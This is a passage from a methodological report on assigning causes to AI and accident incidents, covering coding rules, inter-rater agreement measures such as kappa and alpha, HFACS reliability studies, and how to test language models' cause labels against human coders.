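3. Record what a person did separately from what made it more likely. Do not record a state of mind without evidence of it.
4. Record whether the machine broke its specification, met it in a use beyond its limits, or met it in normal use.
5. Support every entry with a quotation, and mark the source as a finding, an interested party's statement or a press report.
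6. Enter "insufficient evidence" if no passage supports an entry, or if the only support comes from interested parties.
7. Derive the cause label from the failures closest to the harm: "human", "AI" or "joint". Count a machine's limits as its failure. If the evidence leaves either side's part open, the label is "insufficient evidence".

After the inspector's report, the nurse case looks like this:

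| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the person did | Accepted the dose without checking the chart |
| What made that more likely | No warning on the screen |
| What the machine did | Recommended an adult dose for a child |
| Specification | Met, in a use beyond its limits |
| Decision behind the machine's failure | Hospital installed adult software on a children's ward |
| Cause label | Joint |

The two hundred correct doses are missing from the table, although they may be the best explanation of why the nurse didn't check. The experiments on automation complacency suggest that such a run makes people less watchful. But the inspector didn't find that the run had affected this nurse, who might have been rushed or new to the ward. Under these rules, coders label its influence "insufficient evidence". A looser rule could let them include it if they marked it as their own inference.

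Changing one rule at a time changes the label:

| Change | Cause label |
|---|---|
| None | Joint |
| Name only the last failure before the harm | Human (the nurse) |
| Name only the first failure on the day | AI |
| Take the label from one step further back | Human (the hospital and the software's designers) |
| Count a machine's failure only if it broke its specification | Human (the nurse) |
| None, but label the case before the inspector's report | Insufficient evidence |
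| Label it before the report and treat the hospital's statement as a finding | Human (the nurse) |

The events at the bedside are the same in every row. Even the rows labelled "human" don't all refer to the same people.

### Whether written rules raise agreement

Researchers in drug safety have tested written rules for assigning cause since at least the early 1980s. They face a similar problem, because a patient's illness may come from a drug, a disease or both. The well-known Naranjo algorithm adds up scores from ten questions. Mouton and colleagues note that its original paper reported more agreement among assessors when they used the algorithm than when they relied on their overall judgement.

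More detailed rules don't always work better. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) reworked Naranjo's questions into a flowchart and revised it over several rounds. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On 40 new cases, seven assessors, all of whom had helped design the flowchart, reached 0.6 with it and 0.44 with Naranjo's questions.

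Mouton and colleagues then tried the flowchart with four other experienced assessors. For each of 48 cases, two assessors chosen at random used the flowchart and the other two used the WHO system, whose guidance is deliberately loose. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.27 with the flowchart and 0.61 with the WHO system. The assessors were already used to judging cases without a flowchart, which may explain part of the gap. But the assessors also found that the flowchart had no instructions for cases in which a second drug might be to blame, and those cases are the closest thing in drug safety to a joint failure.

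Questions about other possible causes seem hard to answer consistently. The clinicians in that study rated another cause as unlikely much more often than the pharmacists did. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* tested a small medical language model on Naranjo's ten questions. The model agreed with human assessors more than 80% of the time on six of them, but only 53% to 64% of the time on the questions about timing, alternative causes and objective evidence.

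Studies of AI incidents report higher agreement, but they seldom show how much of it came from the rules. Ranganathan and colleagues had two people label about a fifth of their incidents with a draft rulebook, then settled the disagreements and refined the rules. Five engineers labelled the full set, and a second round of labelling on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. The study doesn't give a kappa for the pilot, so it's unclear how much agreement improved. The sample was also small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.75 to 1.00. Chen and colleagues reported 0.93 for root causes, but this was the best of several labelling rounds, so it probably overstates how well the rules work.

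Coders can find it hard to agree on the type of failure even with a written scheme. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* revised its definitions more than sixteen times, and agreement (kappa) still ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the type. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, coders agreed less about how the AI had failed than about the kind of harm. The study treats every finding that depends on the type of failure as provisional.

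### Reliability and validity

Agreement between coders is evidence that the rules are reliable, meaning that coders who apply them reach the same label. Validity means that the label correctly describes what it is meant to describe, and rules can have either quality without the other.

Assessors using an early version of the Liverpool flowchart had a kappa of 0.51 for agreement, and 85% of their ratings were "definite". Gallagher and colleagues considered this a fault, because some routes led to "definite" even if the patient had never had the reaction on taking the drug another time. After they changed the flowchart, agreement fell to a kappa of 0.27 on one set of ten cases and 0.13 on another. The drop may be partly chance, because the samples were small and the cases were different.

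*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that Bajaj and an engineer at Meta separately sorted 20 incidents into six categories of failure and chose the same category every time (kappa = 1.00). Bajaj discloses that the engineer had also written a paper cited in the study. Four incidents were borderline. Two involved legal advice or citations that a model had made up, which could count as "Model Drift", because of the model's error, or as "Safety & Compliance", because of the legal trouble that followed. Both coders based their label on the consequence. For an error by a Waymo self-driving car, both based it on the named cause, a gap in what the tests covered.

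Labelling by consequence is a reasonable tie-break if the label is meant to describe the harm, but it can't identify the cause. In one of Bajaj's examples, ChatGPT invented six court cases and a New York lawyer cited them in a brief without checking them. The label "Safety & Compliance" describes neither the model's failure nor the lawyer's. Bajaj argues that the failure was in the system's design, because nothing verified the citations before they reached the court. That may be right, but the perfect kappa isn't evidence for it, because two coders who follow the same tie-break will agree even if it gives the wrong answer.

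Labelling a failure by the cause named in a report has a similar weakness. Two coders who read only Amazon's account of the Kiro outage will agree perfectly, because both will find "user error" named as the cause.

The rulebook that Ranganathan and colleagues used has no category for human error. It counts misconfigured deployment templates as infrastructure failures and wrong or missing headers as model configuration failures. Together these make up about 28 of the 156 incidents, and people presumably made at least some of those mistakes. The rulebook may work well for engineers deciding what to fix, but readers can't use its labels to find out how often human error contributed, despite the high kappa.

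To test whether cause labels are valid, researchers need incidents with independently established causes. For example, they could apply the labelling rules to the first news reports of the Tempe crash and compare each label with the NTSB's detailed findings. The board's statement of probable cause would be a poorer benchmark, because it reflects the board's choices about which causes to name.

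## Measuring how well human coders agree

Percent agreement, the share of incidents to which two coders give the same label, is the simplest measure of inter-rater agreement. It can be high even when the coders have hardly looked at the incidents. About 70% of the cause labels in the MIT tracker are "AI". If two people ignored the reports and wrote "AI" at random 70% of the time and "human" the rest, they would still agree on 58% of incidents (49% where both wrote "AI" and 9% where both wrote "human").

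### Correcting for chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to allow for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of incidents on which the coders agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. If chance agreement is 58% and the coders agree on 79% of incidents, kappa is 0.5, because 79% is halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement.

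Some labels have an order, such as ratings of how severe a harm was. Confusing "minor" with "moderate" is a smaller mistake than confusing "minor" with "catastrophic", but ordinary kappa treats the two alike. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight that grows with the distance between the labels:

κw = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The weights can grow in proportion to the distance or to its square. The choice affects the result, so researchers should make it before they see the labels.

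Cause labels have no obvious order, although someone could place "joint" halfway between "human" and "AI". Suppose two coders agree on 25 human, 10 joint and 45 AI cases out of 100. In the other 20, one coder says "joint" and the other says "human" or "AI", with the four possible combinations equally common. Ordinary kappa is 0.68. Weighted kappa, which counts these disagreements half as much as those between "human" and "AI", is 0.78. The lower figure is more useful for studying joint failures, because the discounted disagreements are all about whether a second party contributed.

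Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of coders, with ordered or unordered labels, and when some coders have skipped some incidents. Its basic formula is

α = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Kappa calculates chance from each coder's own habits, whereas alpha pools everyone's labels. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, treats 0.8 as the minimum for reliable data and values from 0.667 to 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions. A popular scale for kappa is more generous and calls anything above 0.6 "substantial".

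### When one label dominates

These two invented sets of 100 incidents have the same percent agreement:

| | Mostly AI | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say "AI" | 90 | 50 |
| Both say "human" | 0 | 40 |
| Only the first says "AI" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says "AI" | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50.5% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each coder says "AI" 95 times and "human" 5 times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. In the second set, each coder says "AI" 55 times, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 and kappa is about 0.80. Alpha is nearly identical to kappa in both sets.

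Researchers have argued for decades about results that combine high agreement with low kappa, which the physician Alvan Feinstein and the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti called a paradox in 1990. Critics of kappa can point out that it changes even when the coders' skill doesn't. For example, two coders who each label 95% of incidents correctly, whatever the true cause, and whose mistakes are unrelated will agree on 90.5% of incidents in any database. If half the incidents have a human cause, their kappa is 0.81, but if only 5% do, it falls to 0.45.

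Kappa's defenders can reply that the labels are less trustworthy when human causes are rare. The coders' "human" labels are right 95% of the time when half the incidents have a human cause, but only half the time when 5% do, because AI incidents are then so common that occasional mistakes about them produce as many "human" labels as the human incidents do. In the "mostly AI" set, the coders never agreed that a person was the cause. Reporting only the 90% agreement would hide that.

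For users of the labels, the defenders have the better argument. The critics are right that kappas from databases with different mixes of causes aren't comparable, and when one label is rare, a few incidents can change kappa substantially. If the coders in the "mostly AI" set had agreed on "human" for two of the ten disputed incidents, with the other eight still split evenly, kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.29.

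One alternative fixes chance agreement in advance, at 50% for two labels. It gives 0.80 for both sets, so, like percent agreement, it doesn't distinguish between them. A better remedy is to publish the full table and the agreement for each label. In the "mostly AI" set, the coders used "human" ten times between them and matched on none. In the mixed set, they used it 90 times and 80 of those uses matched. Separate figures matter for the MIT tracker, where "other" accounts for 8 of 988 cause labels. Two coders could disagree about all eight incidents and their overall kappa would barely change.

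Neither kappa nor alpha shows which way the coders disagree. Suppose that in all ten disputed incidents of the mixed set, the first coder says "AI" and the second says "human". Kappa is still 0.80, but the first coder reports that AI caused 60% of incidents and the second reports 50%.

### How consistently people use HFACS

*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) reports the largest test by number of coders. After two days of HFACS training, 125 safety professionals sorted 95 short statements into the system's 19 categories. Each statement described one causal factor from a real accident report, and five statements belonged to each category.

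On average, two coders chose the same category for 69% of statements, and alpha was 0.67. They agreed more often on which of HFACS's four levels applied, with 85% agreement and an alpha of 0.79. The statements were spread over the categories much more evenly than real accidents are, so chance agreement was only about 5%.

Agreement on single categories ranged from 0.46 for decision errors to 0.82 for the physical environment and for supervisors' failure to correct a known problem. The technology category, where HFACS puts most machine failures, had an alpha of 0.65. That is "substantial" on the popular scale for kappa but unreliable by Krippendorff's standard.

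Some of the statements show where the coders parted:

| Statement, in short | Most common category | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments failed to show that a vessel was drifting | Technological environment, 98% | Perceptual error, 2% |
| Two identical monorail trains confused the operator | Perceptual error, 58% | Technological environment, 26% |
| Forklift driver underestimated a container's weight | Perceptual error, 73% | Decision error, 20% |
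| Worker smoked marijuana on the job without management's knowledge | Exceptional violation, 50% | Adverse physiological state, 17% |
| Poor equipment layout forced workers off the designated routes | Technological environment, 35% | Physical environment, 29% |

Nearly all the coders agreed on the instruments statement, where only a machine had failed. They split over the monorail statement, which is closer to a joint failure because the trains' design and the operator's confusion both contributed. Ergai classed it as one of three compound factors in the set. Two statements are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that coders who have to choose one category will disagree more when a person and a machine are both involved.

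In the marijuana case, Ergai thinks that some coders labelled the drug's effect on the worker instead of the act of smoking it.

Coders also disagree with themselves. When 59 of the participants repeated the exercise two weeks later, they chose the same category as before for 78% of statements, with an alpha of 0.77. The dissertation calls the unreliable categories a "cause for considerable concern", but the journal version, by Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), concludes that the results support the reliability of HFACS. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who created HFACS, co-wrote the journal version.

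Studies of whole accident archives have typically used far fewer coders. In *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, Li and Harris (2005) examined 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force between 1978 and 2002. An instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist coded them independently. Kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 across 18 categories, while percent agreement, according to Ergai, ranged from 72% to 96%. Percent agreement was probably higher partly because some categories applied to few accidents, and the coders mostly agreed that those categories were absent. With only two coders, it is hard to know whether another pilot and psychologist would have agreed as closely.

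### Agreement on what was not a cause

The US military's version of HFACS adds a layer of detailed codes, 147 of them when Paul O'Connor first tested it. In *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense* (2008), O'Connor had 123 naval aviators each code one of two real accidents. The aviators were training to be safety officers and had practised with the system for two hours.

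For each code, O'Connor compared the spread of the aviators' yes-or-no answers with the spread that random answers would produce. He required a score of at least 0.6, which meant that about 89% of the aviators had to give the same answer. Seven codes in the first accident and ten in the second were each selected by at least half of the aviators, but none of these 17 reached the threshold. Of the codes that most aviators rejected, 72% reached it in the first accident and 88% in the second.

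The dominant-label problem recurs here because any one accident involves only a few of the 147 codes, which makes "does not apply" by far the most common answer. Many of these answers take little skill. If the weather was fine, for example, every coder can reject the weather codes. Average agreement over all the codes would therefore look good even though the aviators disagreed about the causes.

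O'Connor also compared the aviators with two experts, who had agreed on 21 codes for the first accident and 26 for the second. The aviators matched the experts more often than chance on only six of the 21 codes and nine of the 26. The experts chose "inattention" for both accidents, but only 45% of the aviators did so for the first and 28% for the second. For the second accident, 80% of the aviators chose "complacency", whose definition also mentions reduced attention. O'Connor attributes the disagreement to overlapping definitions like these and thinks at least a third of the codes could be removed. An AI incident database with separate categories for inattention and automation complacency would have the same problem.

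Two later studies gave the coders more help. In one, *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system used by trained raters* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010), 22 trained officers coded an aviation incident from an interview with someone involved. The average kappa was 0.75, but at least half of the officers agreed on only 22.5% of the codes that anyone selected, compared with 84.4% of the unselected ones. According to Ergai, the researchers used a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement in advance, which would help explain the high average.

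In *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, O'Connor and Walker (2011) divided 204 student safety officers into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from one of two accidents. At least half of the groups agreed on just 14.6% of the selected codes. Discussion may have helped within each group, but it did not lead different groups to the same causes. The groups also had a harder task than the aviators in the first study, because they worked from a body of evidence rather than a summary.

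The Department of Defense has since revised the system, so these figures don't describe the current version.

### The dispute over the 2015 review

Researchers have drawn different conclusions about HFACS itself from such results. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Agreement was better when coders had more training and when researchers had changed the original framework less.

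Bruce Burnham of the Air Force Safety Center argued in a letter to the journal (Burnham, 2017) that the review had misrepresented O'Connor's three studies by listing them as "reliable" based on their overall figures. Those figures were high mainly because coders had rejected codes that plainly didn't apply. By his count, only six of the 14 papers had set out to test agreement between coders, and five of those had found HFACS unreliable. He added that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the military version was unreliable.

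Shappell replied that the detailed codes "are not HFACS", and that the review had tried to separate agreement on them from agreement on the main categories. He thought it unwise to discard the whole framework when the military could have cut the number of codes. He also blamed poor results on too little training, too few accidents, and tasks that required coders to find the causal factors before classifying them.

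Burnham is right about the overall figures, since an average over mostly irrelevant codes is a poor measure of how well coders identify causes. Shappell is right that low agreement with 147 codes doesn't prove low agreement with 19. Ergai's results partly fit Shappell's view, because agreement was higher with the four levels than with the 19 categories. But Burnham also counted three studies that tested the original categories, and two found agreement too low. Ergai's study, with 125 coders, is better evidence for the original system than anything in the review, though its coders had an easier job than most investigators do.

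### Finding a factor and classifying it

Before choosing a category, someone who codes a full accident report has to notice each factor, decide whether it contributed to the harm, and decide whether to treat it as one factor or two. Coders can disagree at every step. Ergai's participants were given ready-made statements, so they only had to choose the category.

The earlier steps can considerably lower overall agreement. Suppose a report contains 100 factors and two coders each independently notice 80 of them. They will have about 64 in common. If they then choose the same category for 69% of those, as Ergai's coders did, they will match on about 44 of the original 100.

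Measured agreement on full reports is about that low, or lower. In a study Ergai describes, 11 Australian air traffic control officers coded two incident reports with a military version of HFACS and agreed on about 40% of categories. In another part of that study, four coders recoded five reports after several months and matched their own earlier categories less than half the time.

But ready-made factors don't guarantee agreement. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, Olsen (2011) gave three human factors specialists and four air traffic controllers the findings from 14 reports to classify. According to Ergai, both groups agreed on only about 35% of categories, with the specialists doing no better than the controllers. Everyone had learned HFACS from a workbook, so the lack of classroom training may partly explain the low agreement. Training seems to help elsewhere too. In *Coding Human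 Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues report that three trained analysts reached kappas of about 0.64 when they used HFACS to sort observations from heart operations.

People who label AI incidents from news stories have the harder task of both identifying the factors and classifying them, and journalists have already chosen which factors to mention. A database could separate the steps by having one group list the factors and another classify them. Agreement would then look better in the second step, but only because disagreements about which factors to list would occur in the first.

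### AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet

Agreement is harder to measure when the result is a diagram. Hulme and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, trained safety practitioners to use AcciMap, CAST and a newer method, AcciNet, which links causes to a network of the tasks people and machines were doing. Thirty of them analysed the Tempe crash with all three methods and repeated the analyses four weeks later. As in Ergai's study, the researchers supplied the contributing factors, and for CAST and AcciNet they also supplied the finished diagram of the system.

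The researchers scored agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical analyses and 0 for unrelated ones. (For the two sets of 100 incidents above, it gives the same results as kappa.) They compared ten of the practitioners with one another:

| Method | Different analysts (median) | Same analyst, four weeks later (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.49 | 0.47 |
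| AcciNet | 0.34 | 0.48 |

None of the methods came close to the 0.8 that the researchers considered acceptable. CAST had the highest agreement between analysts, but its users had only 17 factors to place, compared with 37 for AcciMap and 35 for AcciNet. The shorter list may account for some of its lead.

AcciMap's weak point was its arrows, which show what influenced what. When one analyst put a factor on a particular level, another typically did the same 57% of the time, but the figure for arrows was only 27%. Analysts who repeated the task four weeks later redrew, on average, only 36% of their own earlier arrows. This inconsistency is a reason to treat any single arrow as one analyst's opinion. Hulme and colleagues also describe a healthcare study in which three teams drew AcciMaps of the same incident, with 15, 21 and 31 links.

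The rate of false alarms was below 10% for all three methods, but a low rate was easy to achieve. An analyst who draws one arrow from a factor leaves out dozens of other possible arrows, most of which nobody would have thought to draw. The same kind of easy agreement raised the averages for the military version of HFACS.

Comparing published analyses of the same accident is less controlled but more realistic. Several research teams analysed the 2014 sinking of the ferry Sewol off South Korea, which killed more than 300 people. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared two of these studies that used AcciMap with two that used STAMP. The causal factors overlapped by 65% between the two STAMP studies, 38% between the two AcciMap studies, and 8% between the two methods.

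Each method was used in only one pair of studies, so the difference between 65% and 38% could be due as much to the teams as to the methods. The figures also depend on who decides whether two differently worded factors are the same. An earlier conference paper on the same four studies (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017) put the overlaps at 61% and 31%. The 8% is harder to explain in these ways because it is so much lower than the overlap for either method. It fits the argument that investigators find what their method leads them to look for. It doesn't show that either method is wrong, since the lists could both be accurate but incomplete.

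### The ceiling for a classifier

Researchers usually score a classifier against reference labels that people wrote. Mistakes in those labels lower its score even when the classifier is right.

A simple model roughly estimates the size of this effect. Suppose two coders are equally good, and each either knows the correct label or guesses, picking each label about as often as that label is correct. Suppose also that their guesses are independent. If the kappa between them is κ, a classifier that was always right would have a kappa of √κ against either one. That would be about 0.82 for a human kappa of 0.67, like Ergai's, and about 0.68 for decision errors, where the human kappa was 0.46.

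So a classifier that slightly exceeds the agreement between human coders hasn't necessarily gone wrong, but a score well above the square root of that agreement is more suspicious. Coders often make related mistakes because they read the same headlines and company statements, which a language model reads too. A classifier that made the same mistakes as the coders could score close to 1 while being wrong as often as they were. The square-root limit also assumes that each case has one correct label, which may not be true when the choice is between "human" and "AI" for a joint failure.

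Reference labels that several people have discussed should contain fewer slips, which raises the limit on how closely a classifier can match them. But the 30 groups in O'Connor and Walker's study had also discussed their answers. Before treating one panel's labels as the standard, researchers could ask a second panel to label some of the same incidents separately and see how often the panels agree.

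The ceiling depends on the categories, the coders and the material. In the studies described earlier, coders who had refined their rules together reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 on AI incidents, while trained strangers reached 0.67 on ready-made statements. A classifier with a kappa of 0.65 would nearly match the second group but fall clearly below the first. A classifier's score should therefore be reported with how well people agreed on the same incidents under the same rules, as the next section does for the MIT tracker's pilot. It would also help to report how well each coder agrees with their own earlier labels, because a model that copied one of Ergai's coders exactly would typically score only about 0.77 against that coder's own labels two weeks later.

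## Testing a language model against human coders

Researchers check how far to trust a classifier's cause labels by comparing them with the labels people give the same incidents. Each step below guards against one source of misleading scores.

1. Draw a random sample from the database that the model will label.
2. Add extra joint failures, and report the results for them separately.
3. Have at least two people label every incident on their own. Give them the same reports and rules as the model, and don't show them its answers.
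4. Measure how often they agree on each field. Then have them discuss their differences and settle on reference labels.
5. Score some simple baselines on the same incidents, such as always choosing the commonest label.
6. Run the model several times on each incident.
7. If the prompt needs revising, revise it on one set of incidents and report the score on another set that played no part in the revision.

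A random sample alone will probably contain too few joint failures. If they make up one incident in forty, a sample of 200 will have about five. Researchers can find more by searching for reports in which a person was supposed to supervise or check the system. Choosing reports by the classifier's own labels would work less well, because it would miss the joint failures that the classifier mislabels.

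Adding extra joint failures to a random sample distorts the overall score unless researchers weight them. Suppose a random sample of 300 incidents includes 30 joint failures, and the researchers add 100 more. The model is right on 60% of joint failures and 95% of everything else. Counting all 400 incidents equally gives a score of 84%, but the model would be right on 91.5% of the database, where only one incident in ten is a joint failure. Readers can't tell from either overall score that the model is right on only 60% of joint failures.

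### The MIT tracker's pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot test of its tracker in June 2026. The team chose ten incidents from the AIID, one from each of the seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports separately, following the same instructions as the model and using no outside knowledge. They then discussed their differences and agreed on reference labels.

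Eight models labelled the same incidents: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; OpenAI's GPT 5.2; Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B; and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. All eight came out between March 2025 and February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

The team compared each model's agreement with the reference labels to the reviewers' agreement with each other before their discussion.

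| Taxonomy | Ratings | Models compared with the reviewers, original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several models did as well or better; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 and Kimi K2.5 were furthest ahead |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Much worse; four of the eight models agreed with the reference labels less than chance would predict |
| Risk domain | 10 | Most were about level; Gemini 3 Flash was clearly ahead |
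| Risk subdomain | 10 | Some fell short, by about one incident |
| Causal | 30 | Every model was comfortably ahead |

The reviewers set a low bar for harm severity. Their weighted kappa was only 0.31, compared with 0.56 for the EU AI Act levels.

To improve the EU AI Act results, the team had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where the models had disagreed with the reviewers, and propose clarifications to the prompt. The team tried each of its five proposals alone and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies.

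However, the team tested the new prompts on the same ten incidents that had inspired them, so the clarifications may suit those incidents better than others. Trying several prompts and keeping the best also inflates the score. A prompt that is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least 9 out of 10. With six such prompts, the chance that at least one does so is 62% if their mistakes are unrelated. Prompts that differ by a few sentences will share many mistakes, so the real figure is lower, but still above 15%. The team said in June that its next, larger study would hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check the tracker's performance.

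The team also ran each model three times on every incident. Opus 4.6 repeated its rating 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 69%, averaged over the five taxonomies. A model whose label changes between runs can't be right every time. High consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, though, since a program that always answers "AI" is perfectly consistent. Taking the most common answer from several runs would remove some of the random variation but none of the systematic error.

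### Why the causal labels looked easy

The MIT team called the causal taxonomy the least difficult of the five, but this is weak evidence that the models can tell whether a person or an AI system was the cause.

The causal score pools three fields: Entity (human, AI or other), Intent and Timing. In the AIID as a whole, 97% of incidents have the same Timing value, "post-deployment", so a model can get that field right almost every time without reading the reports. If a model matched the reviewers on all ten Timing labels, nine Intent labels and six Entity labels, its pooled score would be 25 out of 30, or 83%. It would still have got four of the ten cause labels wrong. (The pilot's own summary describes the causal taxonomy as covering the stage of the AI lifecycle and whether the harm was intentional, and leaves out Entity altogether.)

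A classifier that always chose the most common value in each field would match 97% of the tracker's Timing labels, 71% of its Entity labels and 57% of its Intent labels, an average of 75%. The ten pilot incidents had a different mix of labels, so the baseline for them could be higher or lower. Without knowing that baseline, nobody can tell how much of a model's causal score came from reading the reports.

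The comparison with the reviewers also favours the models. The human baseline is how often two fallible reviewers agree with each other, while a model's score is how often it agrees with labels that the reviewers have partly corrected through discussion. For example, a field might have two possible labels, with each reviewer right 80% of the time, their mistakes unrelated, and their discussion always leading to the correct label. The reviewers would then agree on 68% of incidents (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). A model that is right 70% of the time would beat that baseline despite being worse than either reviewer.

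A fairer test would score each reviewer's original labels against the reference labels too. That comparison would give the reviewers a slight advantage, because they helped to write the reference labels, but a second panel could write them instead.

### What ten incidents can establish

Even with a better design, ten incidents couldn't give a precise answer. Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples, puts a 95% confidence interval around an observed score:

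(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of matches, n is the number of incidents and z is 1.96. For 9 matches out of 10, p is 0.9 and the interval runs from about 60% to 98%, so the model could be wrong about anywhere from 2% to 40% of incidents. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method, also called the exact method, gives an interval of 55% to almost 100%.

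| Matches | Observed agreement | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 87% to 93% |

These intervals assume a random sample, which the pilot didn't have. The interval in the second row is also too narrow for the pilot's 30 causal ratings, because three ratings of one incident provide less information than ratings of three separate incidents.

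The MIT team recognised the problem and treated gaps of one or two incidents as noise, but its conclusion that the models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" is still too strong for the cause label. The pilot is better evidence that the method is workable and that the EU AI Act prompt needed attention.

A figure for joint failures also needs a narrow interval, which requires enough of these cases. A hundred joint failures would give roughly the precision in the third row, which is a large part of the reason for adding extra ones.

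### Comparing a model with a simple guess

*Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which six models read police descriptions of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas and filled in six fields: the type of collision, any pedestrian or cyclist involved, the type of intersection, whether there was a work zone, the road surface and the lighting. The researchers compared the answers with the state's official crash database. None of these fields records the cause of a crash, but the scoring problems also apply to cause labels.

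| System | Agreement | Kappa | Share of fields answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest code | 77% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Keyword rules | 57% | 0.26 | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 (High) | 39% | 0.28 | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38% | 0.27 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29% | 0.20 | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28% | 0.24 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 0.23 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 0.10 | 25% |

Always guessing the most common code produced higher raw agreement than any of the six models, all of which were current in mid-2026. About 98% of the crashes were outside work zones and 84% were on dry roads, so the guess was usually right. But it scores zero on kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. The keyword rules were deliberately crude. For example, they coded a front-to-front collision if the text contained "head-on". Their kappa still came close to the best model's.

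The models scored low mostly because they left fields unanswered. They had been instructed to return "unknown" if the description didn't contain enough information to decide, and "unknown" counted as a disagreement unless the official record was also unknown. The descriptions averaged 35 words, and officers may seldom have mentioned that the road was dry. When the models gave an answer, it matched the official code 88% to 95% of the time. GPT-5.5 (High) also did better than always guessing the most common code on the two fields most central to what happened. It scored 98% against 87% for pedestrians and cyclists, and 79% against 55% for the type of collision.

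So the headline result doesn't show whether the models read badly or were right to abstain, because the official coders had the full crash report and nobody checked whether each description given to the models contained the answer. Bharati and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which reviewers who can't see the models' output judge how well the text supports each field in 400 to 600 crashes. The third step of the procedure above avoids the problem by giving coders and models the same text.

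The researchers also used an unusual set-up, uploading a whole year of descriptions at a time, about 500 on average, through ordinary chat websites and running each model once. A classifier that handled one incident per request might do better.

Researchers testing a model's cause labels should count "insufficient evidence" as correct when human coders with the same reports also chose it. They should also report how often the model gave a definite label and how often those labels were right. A model could score well on its definite labels by giving them only to easy incidents, probably those where only one party did anything wrong. Joint failures would then be missing from the totals without lowering the model's score.

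Agreement among models can mislead in a similar way. All six models gave the same answer about the light in 99.5% of crashes, but nearly all of those answers were "unknown". Agreement was more useful when the answer was definite. All six chose the same specific collision type for 45% of crashes, and the official record matched it in about 96% of those. People who maintain a crash database could use such agreement to decide which records to check first, as long as they also sample the unanimous ones for shared mistakes.

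### When an incident can have several codes

Scoring becomes harder when coders can record more than one cause. In an invented example, the reference codes for an accident are "decision error" and "training", but the model assigns "decision error", "weather" and "technology".

| Metric | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the two sets are identical | 0 |
| Partial match | Whether they share at least one code | 1 |
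| Precision | Share of the model's codes that are correct | 1/3 |
| Recall | Share of the correct codes that the model found | 1/2 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.4 |
| Jaccard index | Shared codes divided by all the different codes used | 1/4 |

The same answer can score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how it is scored. For a whole test set, micro-F1 pools all the codes before calculating, so common categories dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each category, giving rare categories equal weight.

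Several teams have used such metrics to test models with HFACS. In *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt that took GPT-4o, a 2024 model, through the framework in two stages, first the pilot's unsafe acts and then their preconditions. This prompt performed better than plain instructions, worked examples or general prompts to reason in steps. They also report that the model surpassed human experts at inferring certain errors.

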